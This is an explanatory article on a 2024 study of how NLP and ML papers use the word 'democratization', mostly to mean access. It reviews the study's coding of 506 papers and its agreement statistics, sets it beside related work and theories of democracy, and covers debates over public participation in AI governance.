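# Arjun Subramonian and co-authors on what "democratization" means in NLP and machine learning research

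## The paper and the dispute over "democratizing AI"

Natural language processing (NLP) is computing with human language, as in translation software and chatbots. Machine learning (ML) means building systems that learn from data. Companies and researchers in both fields often talk of "democratizing" artificial intelligence, by which they usually mean giving more people access to it, at lower cost or with less training. In political theory, the word usually has the more demanding meaning of shifting decision-making power towards the people whom the decisions affect.

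In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined excerpts from 506 papers and found that "democratization" mostly meant easier access or use, with little reference to theories of democracy. They concluded that the word is a misnomer for "access" in this literature, and asked researchers either to draw on those theories or to write "access" instead.

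The four authors are Arjun Subramonian of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Vagrant Gautam and Dietrich Klakow of Saarland University in Germany, and Zeerak Talat of the Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. Subramonian and Gautam contributed equally. The four posted the paper as a preprint in June 2024 and published it that November at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) in Miami.

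Subramonian and co-authors were responding to a series of company statements. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in setting up a "democratic process" to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Anthropic, another AI developer, had explored how democratic processes could influence AI development. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, described its mission as to "democratize good machine learning". OpenAI and Anthropic were writing about how to make decisions, while Hugging Face was writing about making a technology available, though a reader could easily take all three statements as part of one movement.

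### Access and public control

People can have access to a service without having public control over it. For example, a town might have buses that anyone may ride, with low fares, ramps and a stop near every neighbourhood, while a private operator in another city draws the routes. If the operator drops the line past the hospital, residents find out from a notice at the stop and have nobody to appeal to. They have access because they can obtain, afford and use the service. They lack public control, which is the power to shape or contest decisions about it, either directly or through institutions that answer to them, such as an elected council that hires the operator.

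Democratic control can also narrow access. Residents who run their own buses might vote to reserve the night service for hospital staff. Participation can also go beyond access without giving people control. The operator could survey every passenger and ignore the replies. Subramonian and colleagues point to a dispute of this kind in citizen science, where volunteers help professional researchers collect data. Supporters see this as democratizing knowledge. Critics have called some of it "participation washing" because the volunteers often have no part in framing the scientific questions and the institutions keep their old norms.

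Subramonian and colleagues rely on this contrast but do not formalize it as a two-part theory of access and governance. They set access against participation, the distribution of power and public control, and move between those ideas fairly freely.

Subramonian's work had already addressed who gets to decide. Subramonian is a core organizer of Queer in AI, a grassroots group of queer people in the field. *Queer In AI* (Queerinai, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023), which lists the group as first author and Subramonian as a co-author, presents the organization as a case study in community-led participation. It won a best paper award at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Subramonian also co-wrote *Bound by the Bounty*, on collaboratively shaping evaluations of AI harms to queer people. In 2024, Subramonian gave two talks on the democratization argument at the University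 of California, Berkeley. In *From "Democratization" to Personal Names*, the version of the talk that the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute hosted on 13 March 2025, Subramonian argued that current use of "democratization" in NLP can be "inconsistent and irresponsible" and risks misrepresenting who holds power over AI and how much control the public has. The other half of the talk covered the habit of inferring people's social characteristics from their names, which Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) had examined in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*. *Queer NLP* (2026), a survey by Subramonian and co-authors, returns to the question of who takes part in research and reports that most queer NLP papers omit stakeholders.

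### Four meanings, and why governance comes first

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to clarify what "democratization" means, a year before the EMNLP paper. *Democratising AI* looked mainly at how AI laboratories use the term, and distinguished four things a speaker might mean by it.

| Meaning | What spreads | Typical means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The ability to operate AI products | Lower prices, simple interfaces, better internet access | Stability AI's promise that its image generator would let billions of people make art |
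| Development | The ability to help design and build AI | Shared models, computing power, training, tools that need no coding | BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year |
| Profits | The money that AI firms earn | Taxes, philanthropy, payment for training data | The "Windfall Clause", a voluntary commitment by firms to donate part of any profits that reach, say, 1% of world output |
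| Governance | Influence over how people use, build and share AI | Legislation, public hearings, citizens' assemblies | Meta's pilots of deliberation among representative groups of people |

This taxonomy comes from Seger and colleagues. Subramonian and colleagues cite it as earlier work, replacing "profits" with "benefits", but do not use it to sort the papers they study.

Seger and colleagues rank democratizing the governance of AI above democratizing its use, development and profits. These aims can conflict. If a public wants to restrict access to a type of AI system, honouring that wish democratizes governance but sets back the democratization of use and development. Wide access is also not always worth having. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from an AI tool for discovering drugs, while a malicious user could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. A small,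 authorized team could run the tool under controls, and the medicines could still reach everyone who needs them. Governments already restrict certain medications, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons. Deciding whether to spread a system therefore means weighing benefits and drawbacks, and in their view the decision's legitimacy comes from its acceptance by the people who will live with the result.

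An opponent would contest the appeal to acceptance. Someone who believes that access to knowledge or tools is a right will not agree that a majority may vote it away. Seger and colleagues leave some room for this view, since they count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes. But the objection does not refute the point about conflict. If access and governance can conflict, they are different things, and that is nearly enough to support the charge that "democratization" is the wrong name for access.

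Seger and colleagues' discussion of Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, shows how easily the two are confused. Mostaque was defending the company's decision to release its models openly when he warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". His warning sounds like an argument about governance, but, as they observe, he was not commenting on how such a high-stakes decision should be made or who should make it.

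A simpler objection is that words change meaning. In the early 2010s people spoke of the "democratisation of 3D printers" and meant that ordinary buyers could now acquire and operate one. Probably few of them had voting in mind. Seger and colleagues answer that when people apply the word to AI, they implicitly assume that a democratic process would have chosen to make the technology widely available. They therefore advise anyone who only means "make available to everyone" to use a less loaded phrase such as "broad accessibility". Subramonian and colleagues give similar advice, but suggest the word "access". The answer is stronger against a company's mission statement than against a passing phrase in a research abstract, where few readers would think that cheaper training meant self-government.

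### What earlier critics had shown

Media scholars had noticed the narrowing of the word well before 2024. In *The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, Sudmann (2019) described how large technology companies simplified and automated their tools for non-experts and opened up cloud services, program libraries and training data. The companies also stood to gain, since outside developers might improve the open tools at little cost to them. Sudmann argued that democratizing a technology also means making it possible to control it, whereas the companies' rhetoric suggested that accessibility had already fulfilled the promise of a democratic AI. A company serious about democratization would have to accept, at least in principle, outside intervention or limits on its own sovereignty. Sudmann thought this unlikely, and took the companies' enthusiasm for "democratic AI" as a sign that the idea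 posed little threat to them.

Burkhardt (2019), in *Mapping the Democratization of AI on GitHub*, a chapter of the same book, found a similar meaning in statements by Google, IBM, Apple and Microsoft, which used the term to mean making AI accessible to everyone. Developers would get software libraries, pretrained models and computing infrastructure, some free and some paid, while ordinary users would get products that use AI. Burkhardt then examined GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to see what this meant in practice. Luchs (2023), in *AI for All?*, pointed out that activists and researchers had called for open infrastructure and community-led projects as an alternative to the big firms, and that the firms had adopted the same language to help them expand. Luchs therefore argued that handing the technology over to the community was not enough and that people also had to rethink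 how they create ML systems.

These close readings of what companies say about themselves are persuasive, but they cannot show how common the usage is or whether researchers with nothing to sell write the same way.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) measured a related question, who gets to do AI research. They adopted a definition of democratizing AI as "making it possible for everyone to create artificial intelligence systems" and gathered 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treat 2012 as the turning point, when a system trained on graphics processors won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and set off an unexpected rush towards methods that need a lot of computing power. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers firms and universities would have published at AI conferences without that rush. Compared with the estimate,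 the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split partly to a "compute divide" between large firms and non-elite universities. Their evidence for this comes from comparing the vocabulary of the papers, so it is less direct than the publication counts. The study is still awkward for the companies by their own standard, because research became more concentrated in the same decade that they were giving tools away. But it is a study of access, and the definition would be much closer to being met if every university had all the processors it wanted, whether or not anyone outside the universities had a say in what they built.

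The nearest forerunner of the EMNLP paper came from medicine. Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022), in *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, searched for articles that mention both democratization and AI, found 2,071, and kept 35 for analysis. They asked what each article wanted to democratize, who the "demos" (the people in question) was supposed to be, and what theory of democracy lay behind it. Four clusters of visions emerged:

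- AI will democratize medicine, mostly by giving patients their own data and devices.
- More clinicians and researchers should be able to build and use medical AI without technical training.
- Access to health data, and oversight of it, should be wider.
- AI should itself come under democratic governance, through public participation or through law.

The "people" differ from one cluster to the next. They are consumers in the vision of AI-driven medicine and professionals where the aim is to spread the tools. Where the subject is data, they are both professionals and the patients whose records are used. They resemble the citizens of political theory only under democratic governance. Rubeis and colleagues concluded that the terms needed a much more substantial theoretical foundation to be "more than misnomers", a charge Subramonian and colleagues would bring against NLP and ML two years later.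 Rubeis and colleagues were gentler about the remedy, however, and did not think "democratization" a false term, because it can make people ask who ought to have a say.

No one had counted how "democratization" was used across NLP and ML research. Rubeis and colleagues did not quantify their results, and they excluded articles that merely mentioned democratization, where one would expect the loosest usage. Seger and colleagues had concentrated on the laboratories. At the start of 2024 it was reasonable to believe that the word usually meant access, but there was no systematic evidence of how often researchers used it that way, or of whether the same research community meant something different when it wrote about democracy itself. Subramonian and colleagues designed their study to provide evidence on both questions.

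## What the wording of 506 papers shows

Subramonian and colleagues collected papers that had appeared before 24 November 2023 in the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive of NLP conference and workshop papers, or at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They fetched open-access papers through Semantic Scholar, an academic search service, and split the text into sentences. They kept every sentence that contained the letters "democra", as in "democracy", "democratic", "democratize" and "democratization", but left out "democrats". This gave them 4,203 sentences, which they call excerpts.

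Many of the excerpts had nothing to do with anyone's idea of democracy. "Syrian Democratic Forces" is a name, and a tweet tagged "#democracy" may only be sample text for testing software. An automatic filter removed such cases using a list of known false matches, and one author checked everything it removed. That left 2,273 excerpts. The authors then reviewed these by hand, opening the full paper where a sentence was ambiguous, and kept only those in which the writers had deliberately used the word as part of their argument or evidence. The final set was 916 excerpts from 506 papers, a little over a fifth of the sentences they started with.

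The authors give two figures for how many papers containing the word they started with, 1,537 and 1,709, without explaining the difference. Depending on which is right, the 506 papers are 33% or 30% of the total. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results below, which all concern the 506 papers or some part of them.

### Four themes and the values attached to them

Two of the authors labelled the first 300 excerpts separately, with no fixed categories. They compared their labels, agreed on a common set, and then labelled the rest separately. This process produced four themes. Social scientists call it inductive coding, because the categories come from the material rather than from a theory chosen beforehand.

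| Theme | What the excerpt does | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratization | Uses "democratize" or "democratization" | 213 | A tool is "democratizing accessibility to otherwise opaque public database systems" |
| Necessary or beneficial | Names something that democracy needs or gains from | 67 | Access to judicial information is "a fundamental component of Canadian democracy" |
| Danger | Names a threat to democracy | 58 | False information leads to "a misinformed public, undermining the democratic process" |
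| Mathematical | Turns democracy into a formal or computational procedure | 35 | "This is a totally democratic method where each vote counts the same." |

The annotators gave each excerpt an explicit theme and, where one applied, an implicit theme. In one excerpt about software that tags words, the writers call it "most democratic" to give each tagger one vote. The explicit theme is mathematical. The implicit theme is "necessary or beneficial", because the annotators inferred that the writers thought majority voting was necessary for democracy.

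Democratization is the most frequent theme, with more than three times as many papers as the next, but it covers only 42% of the 506. The four counts add up to 373, so at least 133 papers fall outside all four themes, presumably because their excerpts were labeled "other", meaning they made no explicit claim of these kinds.

For each excerpt, the annotators also noted the concepts that the writers connected with democracy, such as "misinformation" or "elections", and classed some of them as values, such as "consensus" or "equality". They finished with 110 concepts, 77 of them values. Subramonian and co-authors report that they decided which concepts counted as values by "a subjective, direct democratic process".

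Papers in the democratization theme overwhelmingly mention wider access, ease of use, and lower costs and barriers, while the other papers mention decision-making, deliberation, debate and diversity, which are familiar concepts in political theory. This sharp difference in values is the study's central result. It extends to researchers what earlier critics had observed in company statements, and adds a comparison that those critics did not have.

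Subramonian and colleagues infer that researchers seem to conceive of democratization quite differently from democracy. Their data establish the slightly weaker claim that "democratization" usually appears in this literature without the ideas that accompany "democracy". They compared groups of papers rather than following individual researchers, so they cannot tell whether the same people hold two conceptions or different people are writing about different things. A paper on parliamentary speeches will mention debate because debate is its subject, and a paper presenting a cheap training method will mention cost for the same reason.

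Subramonian and co-authors also found writers using "democratic" for quite different procedures, including random selection, consensus and majority voting. They describe these as mutually exclusive, which is too strong, since courts pick jurors at random and then often ask them for a unanimous verdict. But a system that picks one answer at random will behave differently from one that takes the majority answer, and a reader can't tell from the word "democratic" which one the researchers built or why they chose it.

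### What is democratized, how, and to what end

One author then went back to the excerpts in the democratization theme, looking in each for a target (what the writers want to democratize), a cause (the means) and a goal (the purpose). In one example, the writers restrict themselves to "open source and accessible data collections" because they are "motivated by the goal of democratizing accessibility to research". The author labelled data as the cause, access and research as the targets, and access again as the goal. In that sentence, the writers don't say who would use the research or what they could then decide.

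Of the 213 papers, 59% stated no cause of democratization and 75% stated no goal. The causes given were often reductions in the computing power, time or money needed. The most common goals were access and use without expertise. The targets tended to be as broad as "AI", "NLP" or "research". Subramonian and colleagues object that at this level of abstraction nobody can tell what democratizing them would involve.

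Some of the less common answers show that the 213 papers are a mixed group. The causes include social media and the internet, which are unlikely to be an NLP paper's own contribution. The goals include "fake news" and "commodification", which nobody would aim for, so some consequences must have been counted as goals. Some of the papers evidently describe a change in the world, for example that anyone can now publish online. Subramonian and co-authors likewise report that some writers treat democratization as a separate process that their own research barely affects. The charge of overselling one's work does not apply to those writers, but the percentages do not separate them from those who claim to democratize something themselves.

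A second difficulty with the 59% and the 75% is that each excerpt is a single sentence. One published example reads "We aim at an ambitious goal of democratizing the cost of pretraining", pretraining being the long and expensive first stage of building a language model. The annotation lists a target, cost, but no cause or goal. The rest of that paper presumably describes a way to make pretraining cheaper, which would be the cause. Subramonian and co-authors also did not ask the three questions about the other themes, so there is no baseline. Sentences with other ambitious verbs may fail to state a purpose just as often.

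Subramonian and colleagues anticipated the first of these problems, so they read 30 of the papers in full. To get a varied sample, they used a language model to convert each democratization excerpt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and used an algorithm to sort the excerpts into three clusters. They took five papers near the centre of each cluster and five near the edge. None of the 30 discussed what was being democratized or included a plan for doing it, and very few commented on democratization outside the excerpts.

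This is better evidence than the percentages because it rules out that the missing explanations regularly appeared in the next paragraph. It also uses a stricter standard. Going by the excerpts, about 12 papers in any 30 should state a cause, yet none of these 30 passed. Subramonian and co-authors must therefore have wanted more than a mention of cheaper computing before crediting a paper with a plan for democratization. That standard is defensible, but they do not state it, and a reader who thinks cheaper computing is a good plan for widening access would have scored the same papers differently. The sample is also small, so a dozen or more of the 213 papers could still be exceptions.

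### How far to trust the labels

Two people who label the same sentences will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the agreement observed between the two annotators, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The fraction divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It equals 1 when the annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

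The standard version assumes that each annotator picks exactly one label per item. Here they could pick several, so for the themes Subramonian and colleagues used a version that gives credit for partial overlap. The usual overlap score is the number of labels both people chose divided by the number either chose. If one annotator writes "access" and "data" and the other writes "access" and "affordable", they share one label out of three and score a third.

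Kappa for explicit themes was 0.973, which is nearly perfect. But the largest theme is defined as excerpts that use the words "democratize" or "democratization", so an annotator can assign it by looking for the word. The high score makes the count of 213 papers trustworthy but doesn't support any claim about what the writers meant. Kappa for implicit themes, 0.887, is more impressive because those labels required inference.

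For concepts, kappa was 0.349. This figure matters most for the contrast between access and deliberation, because the values are a subset of the concepts and the authors report no separate score for them. On a widely used scale, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair" agreement. The authors reply that this label applies to a choice between two categories. With 110 concepts, they argue, the annotators were much less likely to agree by chance, so 0.349 "reflects moderate to high agreement in this context".

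The reply counts chance agreement twice, because kappa already subtracts it. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows this. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement, Po = Pe + κ(1 − Pe), where Pe is chance agreement. If we assume for simplicity that each annotator chooses one label and that all labels are equally common, chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels.

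| Number of labels | Chance agreement | Observed agreement when kappa is 0.349 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 110 | 0.9% | 35% |

With 110 labels, a kappa of 0.349 means that the annotators agreed about one time in three, compared with about two times in three if there were only two labels. Low chance agreement makes the score look worse because the same kappa then reflects less total agreement.

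If two annotators each found the right label 85% of the time and their mistakes fell evenly across the remaining labels, their kappa would be 0.49 with two labels and 0.72 with 110. A larger set of labels should therefore raise the score of equally accurate annotators. The true figures will differ because real concepts are not equally common and some excerpts received more than one. Uneven use of the labels would raise chance agreement somewhat, towards the middle row of the table.

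Subramonian and co-authors have better reason to distrust the verbal scale. Moons and Vandervieren point out that its inventors based it on personal experience, offered no evidence for it, and designed it for choices between two categories. They warn that comparing any kappa directly with the scale can mislead, because the numbers of items, categories and annotators all affect kappa. Choosing among 110 labels is also harder than choosing between two, which would explain a middling score but not make it a high one.

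The broad finding is probably more reliable than the kappa of 0.349 suggests, because many of the 110 concepts are close to synonyms. The list has separate entries for "debate", "discussion", "dialogue", "discourse" and "deliberation", and likewise for "access", "available", "affordable" and "ease of use". If one annotator wrote "debate" and the other wrote "discussion", kappa counts that as a disagreement, even though either label puts the paper on the same side of the main contrast. The exact ranking of one value above another is less reliable. The authors could have checked how much the near-synonyms affected the score by merging them and recalculating kappa, but they report no such test.

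The targets, causes and goals have no agreement score because one author labelled them alone, and the labels took judgement. In another of the published examples, the writers suggest that "everyone being able to create data for their model training" could lead to the democratization of AI. The author who labelled it recorded AI as the target and access and use without expertise as the goals, but left the cause blank. A second reader might well have entered "data", since the writers seem to present the ability to create data as what brings about democratization. Enough decisions like that would lower the 59%, so both percentages are best read as one careful person's estimates.

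### What a search for one word leaves out

Subramonian and colleagues left out related terms such as "participatory governance" and "constitution" to avoid pulling in irrelevant papers and to keep the comparison between democracy and democratization. As a result, a paper about letting a community of speakers decide what a translation system should do would be missing from the data if it never used a word containing "democra". This matters little for a study of how people use a word, but it matters much more if someone cites the study to show that NLP researchers neglect public control, since the researchers who take it most seriously may prefer to call it "participation" or "co-design". Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and add that some researchers may have a richer idea of democratization but never write about it.

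Subramonian and co-authors also caution that a paper's text may not reflect what its authors think. Co-authors disagree with one another, and reviewers reward some kinds of phrasing. This caveat weakens conclusions about researchers' beliefs more than it weakens the case against the word "democratization", because readers see the published sentence whatever its authors thought.

The sample has two further limits. Subramonian and co-authors did not separate workshop papers from main conference papers, or NLP from ML, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether one field uses the word more loosely than the other. The data also end in November 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic began their experiments with democratic input only that year, so nearly all the papers predate any influence those projects may have had on researchers' vocabulary.

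### The same word in a neighbouring field

A second study gives a partial check from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology and how to design it for them. Nelimarkka and Vuorenmaa (2024), in *What do we study when studying politics and democracy*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers at the field's main family of conferences up to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates and unusable items, they had 378 papers for "politics" and 152 for "democracy". They sorted each set into the same 13 themes, assigning each paper to exactly one.

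One theme was "technology democratization", which they describe as motivated by increasing access to technology. It included 21 of the 152 democracy papers (14%) and none of the politics papers. For example, writers in this group said they had "democratized access to data analytics". Nearly half of the democracy papers were panels, workshops, posters and similar items, which the two authors set aside when interpreting the words. Technology democratization accounts for 27% of the remaining 78.

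Nelimarkka and Vuorenmaa, working in another field with a different method, also found that "democratization" means access. But they found as many papers that used the vocabulary of democracy for public participation as for wider access to technology, with 21 each. Public participation here means technology that helps people take part in matters such as city planning or legislation. The 27% is hard to compare with the 42% for NLP and ML, because Subramonian and colleagues searched the full text and could give a paper several themes, while Nelimarkka and Vuorenmaa worked mainly from titles and abstracts and allowed only one. Nelimarkka and Vuorenmaa also searched for "democracy", "democratic" and "democratical" and relied on the database to match related forms, so they may have missed papers that only used "democratize".

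Subramonian and co-authors did not calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between labelers. The lead author and a research assistant classified the papers independently and discussed their disagreements. The team argues that agreement scores are uncommon in their field's literature reviews and hard to do properly with interdisciplinary material. Instead, they compared their themes with 69 topics that a statistical program had extracted from the papers, and found no mismatch that required them to start again. This comparison makes it less likely that they overlooked a large theme, but it cannot show that a second team would have put the same 21 papers under democratization.

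The two studies have similar findings but reach different verdicts. Nelimarkka and Vuorenmaa treat democratization as one research movement's term for making technology more accessible, and do not call it a misnomer. They worry that researchers who use the same words for different things will misunderstand one another, and they ask authors to be more explicit about what is democratic in their work. Someone could accept every number in the NLP study and still prefer this milder advice.

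No one seems to have repeated the count on NLP or ML papers published since November 2023, and individual papers since then use the word differently. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), on the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, still uses "democratization" to mean lowering barriers and making tools, knowledge and infrastructure available to everyone. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that effectively "democratizing AI" requires democratic governance. But Ovadya had already helped write the 2023 taxonomy that put governance first, so the later paper is poor evidence that anyone else has changed their usage.

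## What papers cite, and what democratic theory would ask of them

Subramonian and colleagues also looked at how often papers use words containing "democra", where they use them, and what they cite, because a paper that uses "democratization" loosely in one sentence might still draw on political theory elsewhere. 76.1% of the papers use such a word only once. Most uses fall in the abstract, introduction or conclusion, where authors explain why their work matters. Few fall in the methods or results, where an idea of democracy would have to shape the research itself. Even among the nine papers with seven or more mentions, some were mathematical and repeatedly called formal objects "democratic" without connecting them to any theory of democracy.

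The references lean heavily towards the authors' own fields. Computer science receives 48.4% of them, linguistics 12.9% and mathematics 9.7%, which leaves 29% for everything else. Political science gets 5.8%. The study calls a reference "extra-disciplinary" if the cited work lies outside computer science, mathematics and linguistics. By that definition, 181 papers cite no extra-disciplinary work, 88 cite exactly one, and 220 cite two or more. (These add up to 489, so 17 of the 506 papers are missing, presumably for lack of reference data.)

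Semantic Scholar, which supplied the data, also predicts the purpose of each citation. It classed 82.3% of the extra-disciplinary citations as background, 15.5% as support for methods and about 2% as related to results. Subramonian and colleagues then read the 15 papers that had extra-disciplinary citations of all three kinds. They judged that only the nine that cited political science or economics in all three ways engaged meaningfully with democratic theory.

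One paper Subramonian and co-authors praise is *Public Dialogue*, a study of tolerance in online discussions by Mukherjee and colleagues (2013). Mukherjee and colleagues based their method on the work they cite on public spheres, deliberative democracy and disagreement. They also used it to interpret their results, discussing what happens to deliberation, and to society, when sustained disagreement turns into intolerance.

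### What citation counts cannot show

An extra-disciplinary citation may have nothing to do with democracy. The second most cited extra-disciplinary work in the collection is Jacob Cohen's 1960 article introducing kappa, which counts as extra-disciplinary because it appeared in a psychology journal. Another entry in the top nine, "CUNY Academic Works", is a university's online repository, not a work. Some of the 220 papers that seem to draw on other disciplines may therefore have cited only statistics from outside their field. A single background citation can also supply the idea behind a whole paper, and an automatic label would not show this.

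The study also has no comparison group. Papers that mention democracy may cite outside their field more often than other NLP and ML papers, even if less often than Subramonian and colleagues would like.

More seriously, the citation figures pool all 506 papers, only 213 of which belong to the democratization theme, so they don't show that researchers who "democratize" a technology read less political theory than researchers who study elections. The examples of good practice have a similar limitation. They are the work on tolerance, a mathematical model of representative democracy, an analysis of questions in the British parliament, and a study of the language of the US Supreme Court. All four are about politics, so they show how to study democracy well but not how to democratize a translation system.

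### Four theories and what they would require

For that researcher, Subramonian and colleagues sketch several theories of democracy as a starting point. Suppose a university team builds a translation system for a minority language and announces that it has democratized translation. If the system is free and runs on a cheap phone, the team has widened access, but democratization under any of these theories would require something more.

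In **deliberative democracy**, people debate a policy or technology on its merits and then decide together what to do with it. The team would have to bring speakers of the language together to debate, for example, which dialect the system should treat as standard, and then act on their decision. A questionnaire would not be enough, because respondents never hear one another's reasons. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, describes two citizens' juries that Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened in 2019. The juries, groups of randomly selected people who study an issue before giving a view, weighed the accuracy of AI systems against how well people can explain their outputs. Lin adds that much depends on who chooses the jury's question and whether anyone has to follow its answer.

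**Plural public spheres** are Nancy Fraser's alternative to the single public sphere associated with Jürgen Habermas, an arena in which citizens discuss matters of common concern. When the public is large and diverse, a single arena favours the loudest voices and the majority. Fraser argued that several smaller arenas represent people better. The translation team might therefore meet separately with speakers of the smaller dialects. Subramonian and colleagues advise researchers who consult a large group to divide it into smaller segments. Their advice captures only part of Fraser's idea, since she had in mind arenas that subordinated groups form for themselves, and dividing participants into segments does not necessarily create one.

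**Democratic and authoritarian technologies** are terms from a 1964 essay by Lewis Mumford. A democratic technology gives people access and agency and spreads power, while an authoritarian one concentrates power among a few people. By this test, it matters whether speakers can run, repair and alter the translation system without the university's permission. Mumford's theory therefore supports calling access part of democratization, but not all of it.

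*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common claims about AI, argues along similar lines and is pessimistic about large language models. It holds that small, specialized systems might still come under democratic control, but that large language models, like nuclear power, take so much organization, energy and expertise that only powerful bodies can run them. The comparison with nuclear power supports a narrower conclusion, that central operation rules out Mumford's kind of democratic technology but does not rule out public control. Few communities could operate a reactor, but an elected government can license one, inspect it and shut it down.

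**Radical egalitarianism**, which Subramonian and colleagues take from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, requires that everyone have equal access to democratic processes and that those processes dismantle systems of oppression. Under this theory, the team would have to involve speakers at every stage, starting with the decision to collect recordings, and remove whatever keeps some of them away. Subramonian and colleagues observe that papers on democratization also value access but do not connect it to equal access to democratic processes. This is probably the clearest account of what is wrong with the usage. A farmer who can use the translation app on a phone may still be unable to join the meeting where people decide what happens to the recordings.

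The theories can conflict. Under Mumford's, speakers would be given the model and could change it as they pleased, but an assembly of speakers might deliberate and vote to keep it off the internet. The paper does not say how to choose between the theories, so researchers who follow its advice to "draw on theory" must work that out themselves.

### What the paper recommends

The easier recommendation is to write "access" when one means access. The researchers who aimed at "democratizing the cost of pretraining" could have said that they wanted to make pretraining affordable for, say, university laboratories. They would have lost nothing, and readers would have known who was supposed to benefit.

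Subramonian and colleagues ask researchers who do mean democratization to state its targets, causes, methods and goals, which most of the excerpts they examined did not do. They also ask these researchers to say what fully democratic work would look like in their case, where the public can and cannot take part, and which theory informs their view, or to admit that none does.

The translation team might write that it wanted to democratize decisions about dialect and data (the target) so that speakers could govern the use of their own language (the goal). It might add that it gave an elected board of speakers a veto (the cause), and that the board debated each release in public before voting (the method, taken from deliberative theory). It would then have to list what remained undemocratic, perhaps that speakers living abroad had no vote and that the system rests on a pretrained model from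 a company the board cannot influence. This list is the most useful part because it keeps readers from mistaking a small gain in control for a large one.

### The ordinary meaning of "democratize"

English speakers commonly use "democratize" to mean making something widely available, as they did with 3D printers. On that view, researchers have chosen a loose word but have not made a mistake. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues want to reserve the phrase "democratizing AI" for collective governance, but even they use the word in the looser sense. To show that access can be harmful, they recall a 1950s children's science kit that contained uranium and say that people are now grateful for rules against "such a democratization of uranium". They also write that 3D printers "have democratized guns". Readers immediately understand that both phrases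 refer to availability, not voting.

This is good evidence that the wider sense exists, and it makes "misnomer" too strong. The best reply is that the same phrases are jarring because "democratize" normally expresses approval. "Widening access to guns" leaves open whether that is a good thing, whereas a company that says it "democratizes" its product is praising itself. Both senses are also in use in AI, which was rarely the case with 3D printers, because some companies and scholars now use "democratizing AI" to mean letting the public decide.

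Lin proposes a milder rule that lets people use the label for different things as long as they make clear which one they mean. Lin sees a danger of "democracy washing", where a vague and flattering label discourages people from examining what a company is doing. The rule would remove the ambiguity, but an author who has to explain that "democratize" means "widen access to" could just write "widen access to".

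Subramonian and colleagues did not test whether using "democratize" to mean "widen access to" misleads readers. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same abstract, with "democratize" in one version and "widen access to" in the other, and asking who they think controls the system. Without such a test, it is safer to call the word ambiguous than false. The advice to write "access" is still sound whatever the result, because following it takes almost no effort.

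### Doubts about participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand for broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. He argues that the demand does not answer a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that create injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted it.

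Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer two of these in some detail. On legitimacy, Himmelreich holds that AI never has a pervasive effect on people's lives by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has that power. They reply that search engines and social networks have such reach only because of their algorithms. Governments also use algorithms to coerce people, they add, for example in detecting welfare fraud, and civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduce these systems on their own authority, so existing democratic institutions may have had no say. This is a good reply for those cases, but it does not show that every AI system needs new forms of participation.

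Himmelreich points out that the most marginalized people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who cannot attend. Payment helps with the lack of money and some of the lack of time, but paid participants can still be out-argued by more confident ones.

Wielinga and Buijsman argue for participation on the grounds that being heard matters even when it changes nothing. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups divided goods with the help of an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's rules to participants did not make it seem fairer. Letting them discuss and change the allocation did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. The result suggests that people value control even when they do not use it, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants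 may instead have tried out alternatives and found that the original allocation was already the best.

Himmelreich is also less opposed to democracy than his title implies. He concludes that AI should become more democratic through better administrative and executive institutions instead of wider participation. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, also prefer indirect democratic oversight, because they fear that mass participation would be costly and would burden citizens. These disputes are about how the public should exercise control, and none of the three defends using "democratization" to mean access. A researcher who agrees with Himmelreich still has just as much reason to write "access" when the work provides only that. The objection to wide participation does count against the larger hope of Subramonian and co-authors for "truly democratic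 technologies", since they lean towards direct participation and say little about regulators or courts.

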